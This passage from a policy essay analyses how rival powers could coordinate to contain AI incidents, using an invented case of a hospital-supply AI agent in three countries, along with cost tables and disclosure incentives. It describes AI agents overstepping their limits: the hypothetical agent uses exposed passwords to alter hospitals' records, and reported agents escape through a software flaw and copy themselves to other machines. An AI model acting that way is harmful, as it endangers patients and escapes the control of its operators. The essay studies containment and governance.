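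**National authorities** make companies hand over records or stop a system. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly on reasonable grounds, restrict a system temporarily and open international channels, subject to the courts and transparency rules. The Future Society also suggests automatic "circuit breakers", like the rules that suspend trading when share prices fall too fast. Without such powers, the most senior officials tend to make the decisions. RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises in which participants play the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such a group is suited to deciding policy towards a rival, but requiring it to approve every shutdown would delay the response by hours.

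**A political conference** handles disputes that officials cannot settle, such as those over blame, retaliation and access to secret evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that middle powers such as Qatar, Singapore and Switzerland could host meetings on neutral ground. Between crises, a body like the one SCSP or IDAIS proposes could agree on the rules the other layers follow.

### An illustration: one agent, three countries

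The following incident is invented, and all of its durations are assumptions. A company in Power A sells hospitals software for managing medical supplies. It uses an AI agent, running on rented computers in A, to keep their stock records in order. The agent finds exposed passwords and uses them to alter records inside the hospitals' own systems. Appointments and drug orders stop working at hospitals in Power B, A's rival, and in State C. Nobody intended any harm. The developer of the underlying model is also in A and can cut off the agent's access to the model.

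Time is measured from when the first hospital in B raises the alarm. The table compares a case in which officials already have the authority they need with one in which they must ask for it during the emergency.

| Step | Time with authority in advance | Done by hour | Time without it | Done by hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital rules out an ordinary fault and calls B's cyber centre | 3 hours | 3 | 3 hours | 3 |
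| Centre connects several cases and traces them to computers in A | 3 hours | 6 | 3 hours | 6 |
| B's desk warns A and C, and A's desk accepts the warning | 1 hour | 7 | 12 hours | 18 |
| A gets records from the firm that rents out the computers | 3 hours | 10 | 24 hours | 42 |
| Developer matches the records to the agent | 4 hours | 14 | 4 hours | 46 |
| A orders a shutdown and the companies carry it out | 2 hours | 16 | 12 hours | 58 |
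| Technicians check that nothing is still running | 8 hours | 24 | 8 hours | 66 |
| Hospitals restore their most urgent systems | 24 hours | 48 | 24 hours | 90 |

If authority is granted in advance, the agent stops after 16 hours and the hospitals have their urgent systems back after two days. Otherwise, the agent runs for another 42 hours and the hospitals miss the 72-hour mark. The technical work takes equally long in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the decisions to send and accept the warning, demand the records, and order the shutdown.

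The slower figures assume that ministers on both sides must approve the first exchange, that the computer firm's lawyers insist on a court order, and that A's cabinet meets before the shutdown. Twelve hours for the first exchange is close to what the Americans experienced after the Hainan collision. Some of the faster figures are optimistic. An hour is enough for a warning only if somebody is watching for it, and Services Australia took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email. Four hours for the match assumes that the developer keeps searchable records and has staff on call.

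The slower existing arrangements would help little. If B asked at hour 6 for a call on a link that requires 48 hours' notice, the call could not happen before hour 54. The EU's code of practice sets a two-day limit for reporting. If that limit ran from the moment the developer recognised the model as its own, the report could arrive as late as hour 62.

State C learns at hour 7 that its hospitals' trouble is part of a larger incident. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, an incident escalates when severe harm spreads across a border, and the loss of drug orders at hospitals in two countries could well count as severe. But C may not know which ministry should respond. According to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Australia's crisis framework gives each listed hazard a lead agency, but AI incidents do not fit neatly under any of them. China's guidelines, by comparison,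 already set out a four-phase response. An argument between ministries in C could delay help for its hospitals, though it would not delay the shutdown in A.

### What authority in advance would have to cover

The desk officer's authority is the easiest to grant. Ministers can approve a standard form listing the time, the systems affected and the network addresses involved, and let the officer send it without asking. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel, which is sensible if attribution means deciding who is to blame. The desks would still need to be able to ask which account was running the agent, because A cannot stop the agent without knowing that.

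The power to demand records is harder to design, because A's officials would be acting on a rival's claims. B could exaggerate an incident to learn about A's companies or to interrupt their business. A could limit this risk by having its own officials examine the records and tell B only whether they match B's account. B would then have to trust A's answer until the technical group could look at the evidence.

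A shutdown can also do damage, because the same agent may be ordering medicines for hundreds of hospitals where nothing has gone wrong. If the company had filed the kind of plan Mengesha proposes, officials would know which tasks people had to take over before the agent stopped. A law could limit an emergency order to, for example, 24 hours, after which the government would have to justify it in court. A mistaken order would then do less harm, so officials would have less reason to wait for certainty.

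### What a meeting of ambassadors could do

Suppose a neutral state offers to host a meeting of the ambassadors A, B and C already have in its capital, and they can meet 12 hours after A accepts the warning. That is much faster than the 26 days it took in 1912, but they would have only one incident to discuss and would not need to choose a city.

In the prepared case they meet at hour 19, three hours after the shutdown. They have no part in stopping the agent, but they still have useful work to do:

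- They can agree on a short public account of the known facts, so that the three governments do not issue conflicting ones.
- B can promise not to retaliate before the technical group reports, for example at hour 72, and A can promise to preserve all the records until then.
- They can set the terms on which experts from B and C may read the developer's records, perhaps in the host country and without taking copies.
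- State C can ask for technicians or equipment, which it may need more than B does.

The ready-made agreements of Wilkinson and colleagues would help most here. Ambassadors could hardly negotiate rules for handling secret evidence in an evening, but they could adopt a module that their governments had already approved. Compensation and new safety rules could wait weeks.

In the unprepared case they meet at hour 30, when the agent will run for another 28 hours and A has not yet obtained the records. Their most urgent task would be to get A's government to use whatever powers it has. A conference therefore matters more for containment when the other layers are weak, though it is a slow way to obtain a company's records.

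### Changing one assumption at a time

Each of these variations starts from the prepared case.

**Slow attribution.** Suppose the developer needs four days to recognise its agent instead of four hours, as OpenAI did after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The shutdown would then come at hour 108. But A knows by hour 10 which rented computers are involved, and it could suspend them by hour 12 without knowing what is running on them. This would carry a greater risk of stopping the wrong system, so the law would have to allow a temporary suspension on incomplete evidence. If those computers were only passing on traffic from another country, that country would need its own desk and power to demand records. On the same assumptions, each extra country would add about four hours.

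Registering AI systems in advance could avoid some of the delay. The Future Society notes that investigators often cannot tell which system was involved or where else it is in use, and recommends public registers of AI systems in high-stakes fields such as medicine. The model registration that IDAIS proposes would help in a similar way. Neither measure would be enough to identify an agent, but each would shorten the list of companies to call.

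The agent might be built on an **openly released model**. China Daily quotes the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by scientists from many countries, as saying that such models "cannot be recalled once released". This need not change the result if the agent runs only on one firm's computers, because that firm can stop it whoever made the model. The problem becomes much worse if the agent has also copied itself to poorly protected machines in a dozen countries. Power A could still stop the original by hour 16, but nobody could switch off all the copies from one place.

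The aim would then be to keep the copies out of the hospitals. If technicians start on a fix at hour 14, finish it in 12 hours, and the hospitals install it in another 36, the hospitals are safe at hour 62. That is within the limit, but hospitals do not always install fixes so quickly. Two months after the release of a fix for the flaw that WannaCry used, many had not installed it.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. An incident that requires tracking down copies in a dozen countries is of the first kind, as long as the search can succeed. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience by restricting what an AI system can attack. For a hospital, this might mean keeping backups offline and being prepared to work on paper.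 No forum could arrange that in 72 hours, so governments would have to do it beforehand.

**A suspected attack.** Suppose B's security service believes A's government is behind the disruption. B still sends a brief warning, but it withholds the network addresses for 24 hours because sharing them would reveal how B monitors its networks. This delays every later step by a day, and the shutdown comes at hour 40.

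Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. At hour 7, however, nobody can tell an attack from an accident, so the desks should keep handling a case that is only suspicious. The plan that American and Chinese officials discussed in September 2026 seems to allow for this. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, each side could tell the other when one of its autonomous systems had done something that might look like an attack.

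The ambassadors are most useful in this variation. They meet at hour 19, with the agent still running and B considering how to respond. They could agree that B will release the addresses to the technical group and that both powers will hold back their cyber forces in the meantime. Their promise to hold back should also cover preparations for an attack, since Grey's 1914 conference proposal asked for a pause in military operations but not in mobilisation.

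Power A would also need to speak up early. Once B releases the addresses, A can trace the agent and the developer can recognise it by hour 38, two hours before the shutdown. If A immediately told B that the agent belongs to a company in A and that the government did not send it, B would have a reason to wait. The duty officer could send that message in minutes if ministers had already authorised such admissions. Otherwise the company's lawyers and several ministries would want to read it first.

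## Whether rival powers would use such a forum

The timetable for the invented hospital incident takes it for granted that Power A wants to help its rival. Officials in A with the right emergency powers could stop the agent within a day, but they could also leave B's hospitals to struggle. The case for a great-power forum is therefore an argument about incentives, and it has four premises:

1. Each power would rather contain an incident than exploit it.
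2. Each power will disclose enough for the others to believe it.
3. The governments in the forum can direct whoever controls the AI systems.
4. States outside the forum will help to carry out decisions they did not make.

A joint shutdown across several countries requires all four premises to be true. A warning requires only a sender willing to speak and a receiver who takes it seriously, so a forum could still be of some use if the last two premises were false.

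### Containing an incident or exploiting it

Slantchev thinks the settlement of 1815 lasted because each power expected to lose by breaking it. Whether a power would lose by exploiting an AI incident depends largely on who the incident hurts. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

- An incident that nobody stops costs each power it harms 10 points. Stopping it quickly reduces the cost to 2.
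- Stopping it takes both powers, because B has records that A needs and only A can reach the developer.
- Helping costs a power 2 points in effort, embarrassment and lost secrets.
- A power that holds back while its rival is suffering gains 3, perhaps by studying how the rival's defences fail.

Each cell gives A's result first and then B's.

| Choices | Incident harms both | Incident harms only B |
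|---|---|---|
| Both help | −4, −4 | −2, −4 |
| A helps, B holds back | −12, −7 | −2, −10 |
| A holds back, B helps | −7, −12 | +3, −12 |
| Both hold back | −7, −7 | +3, −10 |

When the incident harms both powers, each does best by helping if the other helps too. But a power that helps alone gets the worst result in the table, so it is sensible to hold back if the other seems likely to. With these numbers, helping is worthwhile only if a power thinks there is more than a 62.5 per cent chance that its rival will help too. Shared danger is therefore not enough to ensure that they help, and earlier contact between the two governments would be useful mainly because it could make each more confident that the other will.

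When the incident harms only B, A is 5 points better off holding back, whatever B does. B can work this out too, and if it expects no help, it has no reason to send A its records.

A might still help because it fears what B would do otherwise. If A would lose 20 points from B's retaliation, a more than one-in-four chance of retaliation is enough to change A's choice. This fear would be strong if the agent came from A, because A's silence would look like an attack. It would be much weaker if criminals in another country were running the agent and A's intelligence service happened to know how to stop it, because B might never find out that A could have helped.

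Some American and Chinese specialists see a shared interest in containing AI incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends a narrow conversation about extreme risks so that both sides can guard against misuse that neither government can contain alone. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, says that an alert system does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that the substance will come only after the two sides have built trust. The table suggests a position between these two, in which the powers need not trust each other in general but each has to expect the other's help in this kind of emergency.

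Competition makes that harder by raising the reward for holding back. If the gain in the table were more than 6 points instead of 3, each power would hold back even in an emergency that harmed both. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire thinks Beijing's priorities are close to this. He accepts that a terrorist group with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries, but believes the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States. Chen reports that China, in turn, sees the American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. Neither account shows what the governments would do in an emergency, but their low opinion of each other makes both less likely to go first.

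### Saying enough to be believed

A government that reports an incident reveals information its rival could use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so a full account sent to Beijing that week would have included a working method of attack. A report can also show what a secret model can do, or which of a country's own systems are easy to break into. And a government that warns its rival about an intruder in the rival's network may have to explain how it knows, which is a problem if it is spying on that network itself.

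Developers have similar reasons to stay silent. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that developers have a commercial incentive to withhold information about what their systems can do and a security incentive not to disclose weaknesses.

China's past behaviour is not encouraging. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium China, thinks a major security incident is the one thing that could make Beijing reconsider its support for openly released models. But Beijing's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would keep the details of such an incident to itself, according to the summary of Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The comparison is weaker when the harm is abroad, because nearly all the evidence in January 2020 was in Wuhan, while a foreign company that a Chinese AI agent had broken into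 would have its own logs.

CNAS (2026), another American think tank, cites China's poor compliance with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement as a reason for vigilance but still favours talks as a way to deliver firm messages. In that agreement, both governments promised to stop stealing commercial secrets through computer networks, a profitable practice. A promise to report accidents would be a smaller commitment but just as hard to enforce.

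The receiving government also has to be willing to listen. In 1999 American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. The Americans wanted to explain their own mistake, which ought to be the easiest kind of message to accept.

Governments could also file false reports. One could exaggerate an incident to interrupt a rival's business, or attack on purpose and then blame an escaped agent, an excuse that the real escapes of 2026 have made more plausible. Accusations over distillation, which means training one model on another's output, show how little goodwill there is between the United States and China. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew.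 China called the charge groundless. An American warning about a Chinese model would have reached Beijing during this dispute.

A government that admits fault is easier to believe than one that blames its rival, because it has less obvious reason to lie. Governments can also test technical claims without sharing secrets. If country A says it has found the agent behind an intrusion in country B, it can suspend the agent for ten minutes at an agreed time while B watches whether the intrusion stops. This would give B good evidence that A controls the agent, but would not show whether A's government sent it.

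McGuire argues that any agreement to limit AI capabilities would be impossible to verify, and Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. These are good reasons to doubt a treaty on AI development, but they apply much less to an incident report, because the victim can compare the report's times and network addresses with its own records. Elmgren and Koh would reduce the fear of disclosure further by keeping their proposed channel voluntary and ensuring it gives neither side a lopsided advantage. However, a voluntary channel would let a government stay silent about its worst accidents without breaking any promise.

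### Whether governments control the systems

A government that wants to help can still share only the information it has. Lee and Hedlin argue that the United States and China must first fix their domestic arrangements, because the leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information that a channel would need.

Two federal bills on incident reporting have stalled in the US Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and large technology companies, commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it does not require them to tell a regulator and sets no deadline. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing a way for the government to receive reports of breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator, and someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

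China has more authority over its companies. Its main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has recently demanded safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. Officials have also visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But Lee and Hedlin find that some agencies lack technical skill, and that many of the most experienced specialists work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records. They want China to close this gap, and they want the United States to make testing compulsory and have an industry body or a government agency choose and pay companies' auditors.

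A channel cannot reliably carry warnings from developers until they are required to give them, but it could still help when the victim reports the incident. Hugging Face detected its intruder without any reporting law, and a Chinese victim could do the same and have Beijing ask Washington about it. This would be slow and would depend on the developers' goodwill, but it would be better than no contact. An existing channel might also give Congress a reason to pass a reporting law.

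Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies are the missing element in the American plan. The industry subgroup that Godek and Elmgren propose would partly fill this gap.

None of this helps much with openly released models, because their developers see much less of how people use them. According to the Trivium podcast, about 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face now derive from Chinese ones, and Beijing could not recall them.

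A dangerous ability reaches open-weight models fairly soon after it appears in closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind, and adds that most Chinese companies release their best models openly. In May McGuire put the Chinese gap at eight months. The estimates measure different things, but they suggest that an ability which one American company can switch off today may, within a year, be in copies that nobody can recall.

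Chinese developers may become more cautious about releasing models. Lee and Hedlin describe a framework from the developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green models in full, but must release yellow ones gradually or restrict access to them, and must withhold red ones until a review. If Chinese companies followed a scheme like this for their most capable models, their government would keep more power to stop an incident.

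The use of computers in third countries also limits what rival powers would report. McGuire says that Chinese companies get round American export controls by renting advanced chips over the internet or smuggling them through other countries. If an agent escaped while a Chinese company was running it on such chips, Beijing would have to reveal a data centre that American officials would like to close in order to report the agent's location. The United States has a milder form of this difficulty when an American company rents computers abroad, since a local government may have to order the shutdown.

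### Help from states outside

The fourth premise is probably true during a fast attack on hospitals or power companies, because most governments would fear that their own would be next. Switching off a rented computer for a few hours would also be a small burden on the host country. The debate about who should belong to a great-power forum matters more when a decision would heavily burden countries outside it.

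For example, hospitals in a fourth country might still depend on the agent that damages hospitals in B. The fourth country's health minister would have to deal with the effects of a shutdown she had no say in. She would be more likely to cooperate if she could see some of the evidence and someone had offered her hospitals help.

The great powers could also pressure developing countries. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that most of these countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about access to it than about regulating it, so they might find a joint demand from Washington and Beijing hard to refuse. But a government that had to comply once might afterwards prefer open models, which nobody abroad can switch off, and that would make the next incident harder to contain.

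Middle-sized powers also have influence. Wilkinson and colleagues list the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that control supply-chain bottlenecks or hold deciding votes in international bodies. In an emergency lasting a few hours, a country with large data centres could matter a great deal, but a Dutch refusal to export chipmaking machines would have no effect. All of these states would matter if the rival powers later wanted worldwide rules.

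Elmgren and Koh favour a channel between the United States and China alone, because fewer parties are easier to coordinate and bring fewer competing political agendas. This is reasonable for warnings, but someone would still have to ask all the other countries for help.

### Whether cooperation has to wait for a disaster

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the powers will accept binding duties before a severe crisis. They call enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" under present conditions. The United States gains little from an international agreement that restrains its companies, because it can regulate them at home. China will not open its models to inspectors. A severe crisis could change this by making inaction too damaging, leaving less time for argument, and weakening those who usually block agreement.

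They describe this as a second-best route and do not claim that every disaster leads to cooperation. The opportunity ends once public attention moves on. They expect the most cooperation after a crisis that harms all the major powers equally and has an undisputed cause. A disaster that hurt only China and appeared to be an American company's fault would meet neither condition and could easily make cooperation harder.

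The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel in September 2026, only six months after the paper appeared and without a catastrophe. The agreement suggests that rivals can accept a modest warning arrangement after near misses and minor harm. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which followed collisions but no disaster, is a precedent. The new channel does not refute the paper's thesis, because Wilkinson and colleagues had allowed for limited coordination in narrow areas, and the channel imposes no known binding duties. Several developments had also alarmed the two governments by then, including the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face.

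Even the modest 2024 statement that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons took effort to agree on, though few reasonable people would argue for the opposite. Sullivan (2026), who recalls the statement in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, warns that no agreement with the Chinese government is easy to reach.

McGuire also thinks a disaster might change China's attitude but considers it reckless to wait for one. He argues that Chinese leaders have never had an experience like the Cuban missile crisis, and that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing of substance before it. This slightly overstates the case, because both countries had signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions there. He also rejects loosening export controls and trusting China to behave well once it has caught up. He would tighten the controls until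 the American lead grew to 18 or 24 months, while holding talks strictly about safety. He believes that a China that felt threatened by American AI would see a benefit in limits on both sides and be afraid to cheat.

The nuclear record gives this mixed support. The United States was far ahead when the Soviet Union accepted the hotline in 1963, but the two agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. Pressure could also give China more to gain from exploiting an American accident, for example by studying an escaped agent before reporting it. Brookings disagrees with McGuire's aim of restraining China's AI development and prefers a dialogue about reducing risks. This seems the better approach for a warning channel, because neither side has to accept a weaker position to use it.

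McGuire thinks the September result may be close to the most the relationship can bear. At a panel that VOA reported, he explained that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it will resist anything that might slow it down. He still thinks talks can build some confidence. The November meeting in Shenzhen is consistent with his view, since it produced talk of joint guardrails and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, but no published commitment. But two months is a short test, and Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks even a modest agreement could become a foundation for more.

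### Which incidents meet the conditions

The premises hold better for some of the main classes of incident than for others. The judgements in the table are rough and assume that relations between the powers are no worse than in late 2026.

| Incident | Prefer to contain it | Disclose enough | Governments can direct those in control | Outsiders help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident that threatens both powers | Yes, if each expects the other to help | Probably, without details of software flaws | For a company's own systems, but not for released copies | Probably |
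| Accident that harms only the rival | Only from fear of retaliation or spread | Probably, if silence would look like an attack | The same | Probably |
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | Yes for a biological weapon, less surely for ordinary crime | Partly, because the evidence may come from spies | Weakly, especially with open models | Probably |
| Attack by one of the powers | No | No | Yes, because it can order its own operators to stop | They may take sides |
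| Mass harm from a product | Usually | Yes, because most of the evidence is public | Yes, within each market | Each applies its own laws |

An accident that threatens both powers is the best case for a forum, provided the AI agent is still running on computers a company controls. Stopping terrorism is their next clearest common interest, but their intelligence services would have to share secrets, and the powers might have no company to call if the terrorists were using a downloaded model.

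When one of the powers carries out an attack, its government can stop the operators but does not want to. The victim would have to threaten that government or offer it a bargain, and that belongs in other channels.

Great powers rarely need to meet over harm from a product on general sale, because each government can restrict the product in its own market, as several did with Grok.
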